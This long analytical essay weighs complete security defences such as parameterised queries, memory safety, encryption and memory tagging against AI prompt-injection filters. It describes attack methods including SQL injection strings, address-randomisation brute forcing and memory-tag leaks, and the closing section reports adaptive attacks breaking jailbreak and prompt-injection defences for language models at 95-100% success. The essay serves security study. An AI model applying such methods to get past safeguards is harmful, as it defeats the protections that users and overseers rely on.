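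A program can't bind the parts of a command that the database needs to work out the command's structure, such as table names, column names and the choice between ascending and descending order. PHP's manual recommends binding all data but says that parameterised queries alone aren't enough to rule out SQL injection. For column names, OWASP recommends a list of permitted choices. If a visitor asks to sort by "price", the program inserts a column name that the programmer wrote, and it rejects any request that isn't on the list. This defence is also complete, because nothing the visitor types enters the command.

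The guarantee doesn't extend to later commands that use the same data. Suppose a visitor registers under the name `tom' or '1'='1`. A bound query stores the name as ordinary text, but if a monthly reporting program later pastes stored names into a new command, the attack works when the report runs. *Ultrametric Convergence of Guarded Automata and Applications to Structural Input Validation* (2026) has the same gap. It offers a formal guarantee for a method of checking the structure of inputs, but excludes values that become harmful when a program reuses them, as well as attacks that exploit character encodings.

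Someone who asks for a complete defence against prompt injection wants a guarantee only against that kind of attack. No fix guarantees that a whole system is secure, and Willison's example doesn't show otherwise.

### Other defences that meet the definition

Memory-safe programming languages are a complete defence against a different class of attack. In C, a program that stores ten numbers and then tries to read or change the 5,000th may read or overwrite whatever is at that place in memory. Attackers have long used such errors to take control of programs. Java checks every position against the length of the list and raises an error if it is out of range, so no input can make ordinary Java code read or write beyond the end of a list.

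The guarantee depends on the software underneath the program. A PHP programmer can't normally make this kind of memory error either, but PHP itself is written largely in C, and PT SWARM had earlier found memory errors in its JPEG processing. Rust, another memory-safe language, lets programmers mark sections of code as unsafe, and the compiler doesn't guarantee memory safety there. Memory safety also doesn't stop an attacker from crashing a program by triggering errors it doesn't handle. It doesn't prevent SQL injection either, and OWASP's example of a vulnerable query is written in Java.

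David C mentions the Memory Tagging Extension, a feature of Arm processors, as another mitigation that deals with the root of a problem. It gives each small block of memory one of 16 tags and can stop a program that tries to use a block with the wrong tag. If the tags are random, a faulty access still has roughly a one-in-16 chance of matching, so the extension may be very useful but isn't complete by the definition used here.

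Removing a dangerous feature can give as strong a guarantee as binding, though often against a narrower class of attacks. MySQL's guidelines describe a visitor who enters `; DROP DATABASE mysql;` to end the intended command and add one that deletes a database. If a program uses the three-step method, PostgreSQL rejects any text containing more than one command, so an attack that adds a second command fails even if the programmer has pasted in the visitor's value. PostgreSQL's stated reason for the rule is that allowing several commands would complicate the method too much. The rule wouldn't have protected Tom, because the attack on his account changed a condition inside a single command. It also doesn't apply to programs that use the simple method, which accepts several commands at once.

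Restricting permissions works in a similar way. If the database account behind the login page can only read the table of users, no command sent through it can delete or change a user's record, however the attacker words it. This holds as long as the database enforces the permissions correctly and nobody gives the account wider ones. An attacker who finds an injection flaw can still read whatever the account can read. The sign-up page has to add records, so OWASP recommends giving it a separate account, which the restriction on the login page's account does not protect.

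## What "when applied correctly" requires

Willison says that parameterised queries protect him completely if he applies them correctly. A sceptic can object that if "applied correctly" just means that no attack gets through, every defence works 100% of the time when applied correctly. A spam filter, for example, stops all spam on the days when it makes no mistakes. The comparison with SQL injection would then prove nothing.

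The formal definition of a complete defence is insufficient because it doesn't restrict the conditions C. If a vendor chose "the filter classifies every email correctly" as C, even a terrible filter would count as complete.

### A test for the condition

To answer the objection, one has to describe correct application without mentioning whether attacks succeed. The description should meet three requirements:

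- Somebody can check whether the condition holds without waiting for an attack.
- The condition concerns identifiable code, so the person checking knows where to look.
- If the condition doesn't hold, a repair can make it hold for good, against every input in the class.

The condition must also be strong enough to guarantee protection, as the definition already demands.

For parameterised queries, the condition is that the program builds the text of each command only from text its programmers wrote, and binds everything else. A reviewer can easily tell which of these two lines meets it:

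```
db.query("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = $1", name)
db.query("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

The line with the placeholder binds the visitor's name, and the other line pastes it into the command. A reviewer can see this without knowing any attacks, and only has to read the places where the program sends commands to the database. Replacing the faulty line protects that query against every value a visitor could send.

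No definition of "applied correctly" for a spam filter is both checkable in advance and enough to guarantee protection. If it means that the company has installed the latest version and sends all its email through the filter, an administrator can check this in a few minutes, but some spam will still get through. If it means that the filter classifies every message correctly, protection is guaranteed, but nobody can know whether the filter does this until the messages arrive.

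A language model retrained after an attack has the same problem. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts together, so no line of code contains the fault. In 2022 Willison called language models "impenetrable black boxes" that even their creators don't fully understand. The phrase "when applied correctly" therefore has a definite meaning for a parameterised query but very little meaning for a retrained model.

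### Queries that nobody bound

The condition most obviously fails when a programmer forgets to bind a value or never learned to. In *Measuring the Absolute and Relative Prevalence of SQL Concatenations and SQL-Identifier Injections*, Momeni, Laverghetta and colleagues analysed about 4.8 million files from the code-hosting site GitHub and found that 42% of the Java files, 56% of the C# files and 91% of the PHP files built at least one SQL command by joining pieces of text. This isn't always a mistake, since the programmer may have written all the pieces. GitHub also contains plenty of coursework and abandoned experiments. But somebody would have to read all those commands closely to know which are safe.

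An unbound query can also remain harmless for a time because other code protects it. In July 2026 WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, released an urgent security update. According to Rapid7, WordPress inserted one search option directly into a SQL command if it arrived as plain text. A check elsewhere in WordPress normally rejected such values. However, WordPress also accepts requests in batches, and it checked the whole batch before running any of it. A malformed request could misalign the two stages, so WordPress ran later requests under the wrong handler and the value reached the database unchecked. An attacker without an account could use this to create an administrator account.

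Nobody reading that line alone could have told whether the query was safe. In *Safe Coding*, a report on methods developed at Google, Kern (2025) blames many persistent vulnerabilities on this kind of dependence. Programmers have to reason about the whole program to know whether one operation is safe, and in a large program they can't do so reliably.

The WordPress case is a good reason to define correct application narrowly, as "this query binds its values". The query was wrong by that definition before anybody discovered the fault in the batch system. A reviewer would have to understand the batch system to apply the broader definition, "no hostile value can reach this query". WordPress (2026) fixed both the query and the batch system, and also fixed the query in an older version that didn't have the batch fault.

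### Names and stored procedures

Programmers can't follow the instruction to "bind everything" because they can't bind table and column names. Momeni and colleagues reviewed ten popular database interfaces for four programming languages and found none that allowed it. When they tried to attack a subset of the applications from GitHub, they could exploit about 23% through a name. They also read all 3,757 public vulnerability reports about SQL injection from 2022 and 2023, and at least 300 of them involved names.

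Chauchefoin's *Why ORMs and Prepared Statements Can't (Always) Win* describes a related problem with libraries that write SQL for the programmer. These libraries usually also let programmers write raw SQL for complicated queries, and those who do can lose the protection. Correct application therefore also requires that the program take any name from a list its programmers wrote, which a reviewer can check too.

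Stored procedures, which are programs kept inside the database that a website can run by name, are harder to review. A website might send the command `CALL find_orders($1)` and correctly bind the customer's name. But if the procedure then pastes that name into the text of a new command and runs it, the customer can still inject SQL. A reviewer who reads only the website's code will miss this, and a different team may have written the procedure years earlier. The review has to include the code inside the database, and the procedure has to bind its values too.

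### Faults in the database library

A programmer who gets all of this right still depends on a library that somebody else wrote. In early 2024 the maintainers of pgx, which connects programs written in the Go language to PostgreSQL, fixed a fault that defeated binding. Binding works only if the library sends the server the correct length of each message. The length field holds numbers up to about 4.3 billion, but pgx didn't check for longer messages, so their lengths started again from zero. A message of 4,294,967,306 bytes would be labelled as 10 bytes long, and the server would treat the rest, written by the attacker, as further messages. GitLab's *CVE-2024-27304* (2024) lists the corrected versions and advises anyone who can't upgrade to reject inputs of that size.

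The security researcher Paul Gerste presented this type of attack that August in his DEF CON talk, *SQL Injection Isn't Dead* (2024). According to the abstract, attackers could inject entire statements into a program's connection to its database. Two days later, Willison wrote that the attack worked on some PostgreSQL libraries but not others. Ten months after that, he wrote that parameterised queries left his systems "100% protected". This was not strictly true for anyone still using an old version of pgx, although an attacker would have needed a website that accepted more than four gigabytes of input.

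The claim can be defended by adding "and the library has no faults" to the condition. This is legitimate if somebody can check the library the way a reviewer checks a query. SQLx, a database library for the Rust language, suggests that they can. RustSec's *Binary Protocol Misinterpretation caused by Truncating or Overflowing Casts* describes how people working on SQLx heard about Gerste's talk, looked at their own code and, without waiting for an attack, pointed to a line that could cause the same overflow. The advisory lists version 0.8.1 onwards as fixed.

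The library's maintainers then do most of the checking, and the programmer has to trust them. Kern acknowledges a similar limit even for mathematical proofs about software, which are only as reliable as their assumptions.

Several other recent faults affected escaping, which some libraries use in place of true binding. A notice published by Openwall (2025) traces PostgreSQL's CVE-2025-1094 to an "incorrect assumption" that text escaped by PostgreSQL's own functions could not cause an injection. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-14179* describes a fault in PHP's PDO interface to the Firebird database, in which a zero byte in an escaped value made PDO drop the closing quotation mark.

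The most awkward case for programmers also involves PDO, which can imitate binding by filling in the placeholders itself. hashkitten found that PHP 8.3 and earlier versions looked for placeholders using rules modelled on MySQL, whatever the database. MySQL gives the backslash a special meaning inside quoted text, but PostgreSQL normally doesn't. When imitating binding for PostgreSQL, PDO could therefore misidentify where a value ended. A program was open to attack even if it escaped one value with the official function and bound the other. Either method would have been safe alone, so a reviewer would need to know PDO's internals to spot the mistake.

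Drupal (2026) announced in May that its website software had a SQL injection vulnerability in the layer of code meant to prevent SQL injection. Visitors without an account could exploit it on any site that used PostgreSQL, even if the site's own programmers had followed every instruction.

### What a repair restores

Willison says that if somebody reports a mistake, he can fix it and be "back up to 100%". This is true of the query he fixes, but his whole system returns to 100% only if it contains no other mistakes.

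Suppose a program has 1,000 queries, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being left unbound. The chance that at least one is unbound is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts against a filter, but an attacker can't create more unbound queries by trying more often. Each repair leaves one fewer, so if the programmers stop adding new ones, they will eventually fix them all. By contrast, a developer who retrains a model doesn't know how many weaknesses remain, or whether the retraining has added any.

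Willison's argument also assumes that somebody reports the mistake before anybody exploits it. In May 2023 a criminal group called Cl0p used a previously unknown SQL injection vulnerability in MOVEit Transfer, a file-exchange product, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. Before the manufacturer, Progress Software, released a fix, customers had no protection on the vulnerable query and no way of knowing that. The fix came within days, but it could not recover the stolen data.

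The repair also has to reach every copy of the software. Drupal published its fix on 20 May 2026, and Corgea reports that Drupal was warning of attempted attacks by 22 May. Attackers targeted the WordPress vulnerability on the day it was disclosed. Wordfence reports in *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) that its firewall blocked more than 11 million attempts to exploit it.

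Few of the attacks on WordPress seem to have succeeded. Wordfence saw no surge in compromised sites, and its finding deserves some weight because the company sells protection and clean-up services, so it has little reason to understate the damage. It partly credits WordPress for forcing the update onto sites wherever possible. WordPress had also arranged for hosting companies to block the attack on their networks. Matt Mullenweg, a co-founder of WordPress, wrote in *Important Security Update* (2026) that this protected the "vast majority" of sites before they received the update. The permanent repair was to bind the value, but partial mitigations reduced the danger while sites waited for it.

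Searching for such mistakes has become much cheaper. Adam Kues, who publishes as hashkitten, found the WordPress attack with an OpenAI model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* reports that the work took just over ten hours and cost about $25. Attackers can run similar searches, so a company that relies on binding has more reason to check its code before release.

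### Perfect use and typical use

Doctors give two failure rates for a contraceptive because of a similar gap between correct use and actual use. The perfect-use rate covers people who follow the instructions exactly every time, and the typical-use rate covers everyone who relies on the method, including those who sometimes forget. Commonly quoted American estimates are that about 0.3% of women who use the pill perfectly become pregnant in the first year, compared with about 7% in typical use.

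Willison's 100% figure for parameterised queries assumes perfect use. It is the right figure for judging the technique, but a company that wants to know how safe its own website is should look at typical use, which includes new employees, ten-year-old code and work rushed to meet a deadline. A company with thousands of unreviewed queries might well lose more data to SQL injection than to the attacks its AI filter misses. Fixed rules for AI agents also protect less in typical use than in perfect use, because people can write rules that allow too much.

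A company that uses binding badly can still find its mistakes and move towards perfect use. But if its filter misses 1% of attacks even in perfect use, its staff can't remove that 1% by being more careful.

Some contraceptives have almost no gap between the two rates. A hormonal implant fails about 0.1% of the time in both perfect and typical use, because the user has nothing to remember after a doctor inserts it.

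### How common SQL injection still is

Researchers rarely track companies over time, so evidence on the typical use of binding comes mostly from vulnerability records. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, ranks types of software weakness by how often they appear in these records and how severe they are. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection second, up from third the year before. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), the list draws on 39,080 records, and the number attributed to SQL injection rose by almost 1,000. Part of the rise is due to a larger total and changes in how organisations classify weaknesses.

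In March 2024, after the MOVEit thefts, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued an alert urging manufacturers to eliminate SQL injection from their products. In a passage that Contrast Security quotes, the agencies complained that manufacturers "continue to develop products with this defect", although effective mitigations had been available for two decades.

David C is much more optimistic, writing that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and that SQL injection is "now rarely seen in websites", thanks to better defaults and methods. He offers no figures, but his remark is compatible with MITRE's ranking. A vulnerability record describes a fault in a product, regardless of how many websites use it, so thousands of faulty plugins and office systems can produce thousands of records while most websites run on frameworks that bind values by default. MITRE also reports that only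 four of the SQL injection vulnerabilities in its data are in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, compared with 20 for a weakness that lets attackers run operating-system commands.

The events of 2026 fit both accounts. WordPress and Drupal each had a critical SQL injection vulnerability within a few months of David C's remark. But Wordfence described the WordPress attack as the first of its severity in the core software for nearly a decade. SQL injection has probably become rare in individual websites, but a single mistake in widely shared code can still expose a very large number of sites at once.

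### Making the mistake impossible to write

Better defaults reduce the number of mistakes, and Google has tried to go further by preventing programmers from writing an unsafe query at all. Kern describes how this works:

1. The database library defines a special type of text for SQL commands, called TrustedSqlString. Programmers can create it only from text that appears in the program's source code, or by joining pieces of such text.
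2. The function that runs a command accepts only this type. It takes visitors' values separately and binds them.
3. An automatic check stops programmers from using the original, unrestricted function. If they really need it, security experts must review their code first.

If a programmer pastes a visitor's name into a command, the compiler, which translates source code into a program the computer can run, rejects it with an error, just as it would a misspelt function name. Programmers don't have to remember to bind anything, much as a woman with a contraceptive implant doesn't have to remember to use it. They can still let customers choose how to sort a list by writing each permitted column name in the source code.

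This also makes it much easier to check that the defence has been applied correctly. A human reviewer might miss one query in a thousand, but the compiler checks every query on every build. Experts need to examine only the small amount of code that can still call the unrestricted function. In the WordPress case, the compiler would have rejected the query without needing any information about batches.

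Kern reports that hundreds of Google applications use these database interfaces and that nobody has reported a SQL injection vulnerability in any of them for more than ten years. Google used the same approach against cross-site scripting, which runs an attacker's code in another visitor's browser, and hundreds of complex web applications together averaged less than one report a year. These are Google's own figures, and they don't include unreported vulnerabilities. But Google is an attractive target, and a decade without a report is strong evidence that typical use can come very close to perfect use.

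A determined programmer can still defeat the system. Kern gives the example of a function that rebuilds a visitor's text one character at a time from letters written in the source code. The compiler would accept the result as trusted. He says this hasn't been a significant problem at Google, because no well-meaning programmer would write such code by accident. Some languages also let programs change a type's private fields. And because the safe function passes its commands to an ordinary database library, an attack using an overflow like the one in pgx could still succeed.

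Cost is a more practical obstacle for other companies. Google can spread the expense of a specialist team that maintains the safe libraries over thousands of programmers. A small firm will usually get this protection only if the people who write its programming framework have built it in. But it can benefit without rewriting all its old code. Around 2019, Google's Android team began prioritizing memory-safe languages for new code. By 2024, the share of Android's vulnerabilities that involved memory errors had fallen from 76% to 24%, although most of the existing code was still in C and C++.

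### Claims that no attack could refute

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, raised a broader doubt about statements of what security requires. He starts from the premise that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because an untried attack might still work.

Nobody can therefore refute a claim of the form "you must do X to be secure". Refuting it would require a secure system that doesn't do X, and no observation can show that a system is secure. If a company ignores the advice and suffers no attack for ten years, the adviser can always say it was lucky. Herley concludes that security advice tends to accumulate, because new attacks give experts reasons to add measures but no evidence gives them a reason to drop one.

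A single injection through a correctly bound query would refute the claim that parameterised queries stop SQL injection when applied correctly. The pgx fault did refute the simplest version of the claim, which assumes that only the programmer's own code matters. The claim would become unfalsifiable only if its defenders responded to every successful attack by saying that the queries must have been applied incorrectly. They can avoid this by stating in advance what counts as correct use, including what they assume about the library.

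Herley's argument applies much more strongly to Willison's 2022 demand for "absolute guarantees", which is a claim about what security requires. If an assistant with a 99% filter operates for years without a breach, Willison can reply that nobody has yet looked hard enough. His premise that attackers will find the remaining 1% has no deadline, so a year without a breach isn't evidence against it. To make the premise testable, he would have to say how soon attackers will find it, in what share of systems, and with how much effort.

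## Defences that rest on secret random numbers

Willison's 2022 demand for absolute guarantees, taken literally, would rule out nearly all the encryption in use today. When somebody logs in to a bank's website, the browser and the site scramble what they send each other with a secret key, often a random string of 128 ones and zeros. Anybody who guesses the key can read the traffic, and an attacker could guess it on the first attempt, but people don't generally call encryption a partial mitigation.

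### Guessing a 128-bit key

A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. Suppose an attacker has recorded an encrypted message and tests a trillion keys a second for ten billion years. That makes

10^12 guesses a second × 3.2 × 10^17 seconds = 3.2 × 10^29 guesses,

or about 9 × 10^−10 of the possible keys. The attacker has roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the right one. Rosulek, in *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations*, a textbook chapter, writes that an attack with a 2^−128 chance of success "should not really count as an attack".

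No amount of guessing can break the one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key that is at least as long as the message and never reused. An attacker who tries every key gets every possible message of that length and can't tell which is the real one. But the parties have to share a new secret gigabyte for every gigabyte they send, so hardly anyone uses it. Engineers have given up a 100% guarantee against guessing and accepted a tiny risk instead, and few security experts consider that a bad choice.

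### Why a filter's 1% is different

People who tell Willison that no security measure is 100% certain can correctly cite encryption as an example. But encryption does little to support the case for a 99% filter, because its probability of failure and the filter's describe different things.

The filter's 99% describes a tester's sample of attacks, and a real attacker can choose others. With a key, the probability comes from the defender's random choice, and the attacker has to guess without knowing the result. If the key has n bits and the attacker makes q guesses, then

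chance of success ≤ q / 2^n, for every strategy the attacker could use.

An attacker trying to guess a secret key can start from all zeros, guess at random or ask a superhuman AI which keys to try. None of these methods improves the odds, because every key is equally likely. The defender can therefore work out the chance of a correct guess without sample attacks or a theory of how attackers behave. The threat model still matters, because that chance doesn't apply to somebody who steals the key from a laptop.

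Randomness isn't enough by itself. Suppose a filter ignored the content of hostile messages and let each one through with a 1% chance. No strategy would beat those odds on a single attempt, but an attacker could send a few hundred messages and probably get one through. A key also lets the defender make the attacker's chance as small as they like, because each extra bit halves it and takes little extra computation. Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, compare this setting to a dial that trades speed for security. Nobody knows how to give a trained filter a similar setting.

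Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same injection may fail once and work the next time. This randomness doesn't protect a model the way a key does, because the attacker can search for text that is more likely to work.

### Negligible probability

Cryptographers call a chance like the one of guessing a key negligible. Informally, Boneh and Shoup explain, this means that it is so small that it may as well be zero for all practical purposes. The formal definition treats the chance as a function f(n) of the key length n. The function is negligible if, for every polynomial p(n), such as n^2 or n^100,

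p(n) × f(n) approaches 0 as n grows.

The function 2^−n meets this definition. The function 1/n^5 also shrinks towards zero, but not fast enough, because multiplying it by n^6 gives n, which grows without limit.

The definition uses polynomials because an attacker can try more than once. Cryptographers count an attacker as efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, so an efficient attacker can repeat an attack only a polynomial number of times. Rosulek explains that if one attempt has a negligible chance of success, so do all those attempts together.

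This definition describes what happens as keys get longer, so an engineer can't use it to decide whether 128 bits is enough. Boneh and Shoup warn that it models the intuitive idea "only very crudely". To judge a particular length, the engineer has to assume a limit on the attacker's resources. Boneh and Shoup suggest that 10,000 computers running for ten years may be the most that a determined and wealthy adversary could manage. If each computer tested a billion keys a second, the chance of finding a 128-bit key would be about one in 10^17.

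### What cryptographers have not proved

The limit of q/2^n covers only guessing. An attacker who has the encrypted message might calculate the key from it much faster than by trying every value, and nobody has proved that this is impossible for the ciphers in common use. A typical proof in cryptography shows that anyone who could break a system efficiently could also solve a certain mathematical problem efficiently, but the difficulty of that problem is still an assumption. Rosulek lists factoring large numbers among the problems with no known efficient method on ordinary computers, but notes that a quantum computer could do it efficiently.

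Researchers sometimes find shortcuts. A hash function condenses a file into a short fingerprint, and it should be practically impossible to find two files with the same fingerprint. SHA-1, a once popular hash function, produces 160-bit fingerprints, so finding a matching pair should take about 2^80 steps. In 2017 researchers found a pair in about 2^63 steps, roughly 130,000 times fewer. Rosulek quotes an estimate that the computation would have cost as little as $110,000 on rented computers.

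Encryption and the filter rest on very different assumptions, even though each is secure only until somebody finds a way through. A cryptographer's assumption is a precise statement about one mathematical problem. It stays the same for years, many systems depend on it, and anyone can refute it by publishing a faster method. The equivalent assumption for a filter would be that no wording gets past it. This becomes a new assumption whenever the developer retrains the model, and participants in the public injection competition disproved it for every model they attacked.

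### Sixteen bits of randomness

Many programs also rely on secret random numbers to protect their memory, usually with far fewer possible values. A common attack exploits a program that copies more data into a space in memory than the space can hold. The excess overwrites the memory that follows, which may include the address where the program will continue. If the attacker puts the address of a useful function there, the program runs that function. Address space layout randomisation places the parts of a program at random positions in memory when it starts, so the attacker no longer knows which address to use.

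In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) attacked a version of this defence for Linux on 32-bit computers. That version could randomise only 16 of the 32 bits in an address, which left 65,536 possible positions. Of the other 16 bits, twelve gave the location within a page of memory, and changing the top four would have broken up the available space.

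The target was Apache, a web server, to which the researchers had added a flaw similar to a real one in an Oracle product. With each request, they guessed the address of a library function that makes the program pause. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the request, and Apache started another with the same memory layout. When the guess was right, the connection stayed open for 16 seconds. The library's functions were all shifted by the same random amount, so one correct address revealed the rest, including the address of a function that runs any command it receives. In ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average and ranged from 29 to 810.

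If the layout stays the same, the attacker can cross off each wrong guess. The right position is equally likely to be anywhere in the attacker's list, so with N = 65,536 positions the search takes (N + 1)/2 guesses on average, or about 32,768. If the server draws a new layout after every crash, wrong guesses rule nothing out, so each attempt has a 1/N chance and the search takes N guesses on average. Even redrawing the layout after every crash therefore only about doubles the attacker's work, as adding one more random bit would.

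Adding random bits makes a much larger difference. At the same speed, guessing 20 bits would take just under an hour on average. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit computers to have at least 40 bits available. Guessing those would take about 115 years, and they thought somebody would notice the attack long before then. For 32-bit computers, they concluded that the only benefit of this kind of randomisation was slowing the spread of worms slightly.

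When the secret number has only 16 bits, noticing the attack may not be enough to stop it. The designers of the Linux defence had suggested adding a program that watches for crashes. Shacham and colleagues objected that no administrator could diagnose the problem in under four minutes. If the program shut the server down automatically, anyone who could crash the server could take the website offline. If the program reacted only to ten crashes in a minute, an attacker could make nine guesses a minute and would need about two and a half days. Blocking the computer that sent the guesses wouldn't help against an attacker who controlled thousands of others.

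### Four-bit memory tags

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension uses much shorter secrets, tags of only four bits each. The processor compares the tag on a block of memory with the tag in the pointer, the value a program uses to find a piece of data. A mismatch causes a fault, which normally crashes the program.

Suppose a program frees a block of memory but mistakenly keeps a pointer to it. An attacker waits until the program reuses the block for something valuable, then makes the program write to it through the old pointer. If the reused block has a new random tag, the old pointer's tag has a 1 in 16 chance of matching it.

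This is a block rate of about 94%, which is worse than the 99% filter. The tags are more reliable against some other errors. The software that allocates memory can always give neighbouring blocks different tags, so a program that runs off the end of one block straight into the next will cause a fault every time. *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (2025) cites an analysis of Microsoft's reported vulnerabilities in which two kinds of error that random tags usually but not always stop each made up just over a quarter of the total.

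*ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (2026) acknowledges that, because of such limits, people tend to see the extension as a bug-finding tool rather than a security feature. The paper still argues that the extension is very likely to make most attacks on memory errors unreliable and detectable. An attack that needed three independent matches would work only once in 4,096 attempts, and most failures would crash the program.

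How much the crashes matter depends on the target. If a server always restarts after a crash, an attacker who needs only one match and can guess as fast as Shacham and colleagues did would probably find it within a second. Phones are a harder target. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, the spyware used against iPhones costs millions of dollars to develop, and its operators aim it at very few people. An operator would hesitate to use it if it had a 15-in-16 chance of crashing the app and leaving a record of the attack.

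### Learning the tags without guessing

The one-in-16 figure assumes that the attacker doesn't know the tags. *TikTag* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to learn them on Google's Pixel 8 phones without causing a crash. To save time, modern processors start work on instructions before they know whether the program will need them, and discard the results if it doesn't. A tag mismatch during discarded work doesn't cause a fault, but on the Pixel 8 it affected which data the processor loaded into its cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker could detect the difference by timing a later request for that data. By testing the possible tags this way, Kim and colleagues found the right one in under four seconds, with a success rate above 95%.

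They used the technique against the Chrome browser with random tagging switched on, which was not the default. They found the tags of two blocks of memory and went ahead with the attack only if the tags matched. If the tags differed, they made the browser allocate the second block again until they matched. An attacker who can do this no longer has to rely on a one-in-16 chance that the tags match.

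Researchers at Google's Project Zero had already looked for a leak of this kind and reported finding none. A reviewer can check whether a query binds its values by reading one line of code, but a tag's secrecy can depend on tiny timing differences inside a processor.

In September 2025 Apple announced a version of memory tagging designed to stop attackers from learning or predicting the secret tags. Apple had concluded that the original extension had unacceptable weaknesses as a defence against attackers, and worked with Arm on a new specification. Apple's processors check the tag before a memory access can take effect, and are designed so that tag values can't influence the work they do in advance. The system also frequently gives the random-number generator a new starting value so that attackers can't predict the next tags.

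Apple's own offensive security team spent five years trying to break the design. The team first tried to rebuild older attacks. Apple expected real attackers to adapt, so the team also tried recent vulnerabilities that seemed likely to survive the new protection. None of the complete attacks worked. Apple still says that "there's no such thing as perfect security".

In May 2026 Calif, a security company, announced the first public attack to take full control of a Mac with this protection switched on. Its staff found two vulnerabilities on 25 April with help from Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, and had a working attack by 1 May. According to Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, published that July after Apple had released fixes, one of them exposed leftover data from the operating system's memory. Calif was keeping the rest of its method for a conference in August. The attack proves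 that Apple's design as a whole is not a complete defence, though Apple had never claimed it was. The two vulnerabilities alone don't show whether Calif guessed the tags, learned them or avoided the checks.

### What makes a random secret hard to beat

If a secret has N possible values and the attacker gets q guesses, the chance of success is at most q/N. A defender can therefore reduce the risk by increasing N or limiting q. A randomly issued four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, but if the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong attempts, a thief has a 0.03% chance. An encryption key has to rely on a large N, because somebody who has recorded a message can test keys on their own computers, where each guess takes almost no time and the defender can't detect it.

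The secret also has to be unpredictable. If a program calculated its 128-bit key from the second at which it started, an attacker who knew the date would have only 86,400 keys to try. If a secret leaks, the attacker doesn't have to guess it, however long it is.

Drawing a new secret after each failed guess adds only one bit of protection if the attacker has to guess the whole secret at once, but it is far more valuable if the attacker can test part of it. Suppose a program has an eight-byte secret and reveals after each guess whether the first byte is right, then the second, and so on. If the secret never changes, the attacker can find it one byte at a time in at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses, compared with up to 2^64 for guessing the whole secret at once. If the program draws a new secret after every wrong guess, the bytes already found become useless. Frequent redrawing also limits how long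 a leaked secret remains useful, which Shacham and colleagues counted in its favour.

A company can also keep the workings of a trained filter secret, but then it has no value of N from which to calculate the attacker's chance of success. The attacker can still send messages to the filter and see how it responds, or start with attacks that have worked on similar models.

| Defence | What the probability is taken over | Chance that one attempt works | Does retrying help? |
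|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised query, correctly used | Nothing, because no value works | 0 | No |
| 128-bit key | The defender's choice of key | 1 in 3.4 × 10^38 | Not to any useful extent |
| 16-bit layout randomisation | The defender's choice of layout | 1 in 65,536 | Yes. It takes about 33,000 guesses on average, or 66,000 if the layout changes each time |
| Random 4-bit tags | The defender's choice of tags | 1 in 16 | Yes, if the program restarts and nobody acts on the crashes |
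| Trained filter that scored 99% | The tester's choice of attacks | 1 in 100 for the tester's attacks, unknown for others | Yes. The attacker can learn from failures and reuse whatever works |

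## How defences built on AI models fare against adaptive attackers

Willison's second premise is that an adversary will find the inputs a defence misses. Researchers have tested this many times on defences that rely on an AI model's judgement. The most informative tests use an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. Few defences have withstood these tests, although the best models of late 2026 are much harder to attack successfully than those of a year earlier.

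### Image classifiers

The problem first became well known in image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples and reported high scores for them.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven made it hard for standard attacks to calculate which changes to an image would fool the classifier. Athalye and colleagues found ways round this, defeating six completely and one partly. One defence had reportedly let the classifier label 46% of attacked images correctly, and the new attack cut this to 9%. Another defence fell from 32.8% to zero.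 Its designers had considered a stronger attack of this kind but dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples against a classifier and train it to label them correctly. The better of the two labelled only 47% of attacked images correctly, though this was no worse than its designers had claimed.

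Designers then began to test their own defences against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost none did so in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Yet Tramèr and colleagues got round all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, using only well-known techniques. Most of the thirteen gave no protection at all. They had picked the defences for variety and published every result, so they did not reach thirteen out of thirteen by leaving out failed attacks.

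The designers had often tested their defences with attacks that had beaten earlier ones, without adapting those attacks to the new defences. A report that a defence survived an "adaptive attack" may therefore be very weak evidence that it is secure.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did the same for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but they usually relied on static tests or on general-purpose automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

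Nasr and colleagues attacked the defences with automated searches and with a model that learned from trial and error. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. The table gives the results of the automated attacks as shares of test cases, not individual attempts.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
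| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds wording that its designers optimised against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
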